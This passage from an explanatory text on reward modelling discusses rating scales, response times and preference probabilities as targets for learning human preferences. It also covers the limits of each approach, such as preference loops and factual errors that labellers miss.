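Numerical ratings give information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, which a single comparison does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on utilities converges to the average utility when there is hidden context. In the 60/40 example, the average would favour B by 1.4. The result requires people to report their utilities accurately and on a common scale. If the minority used only the ends of the scale and the majority only the middle, the average would partly reflect these habits.

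Response times may also help show how large the difference between two options is. Xing analysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of this difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits.

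Xing suggests that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that the labeller failed to notice. The experiment does not test this, because all the differences were of the same visible kind. A labeller who misses a subtle factual error might decide quickly or slowly. Tools that help labellers find the error address the problem more directly by increasing their attention to it.

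### Preferences as the goal

A developer can also reject the premise that there is an intended reward to recover. Pukdee and colleagues treat the preference probabilities as the target of learning. A reward model then succeeds if it predicts which response people will choose, and r* is only a convenient way to represent those predictions. This is reasonable for a product meant to give people what they choose, or for forecasting a vote.

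This goal needs the fewest assumptions. A held-out test bounds the error rate on new labels whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. The people and prompts in the test must represent those the developer cares about, but nobody has to decide what the labellers should have preferred.

Even if a reward model predicts every preference probability correctly, that may not be enough to train the policy the developer wants. If preferences form a loop, every response loses to another one, so the predictions do not determine which response the policy should produce. In the 60/40 example, they do not determine whether the majority's slight preference should outweigh the minority's strong one. If labellers miss factual errors, training a policy to win comparisons does not discourage those errors.
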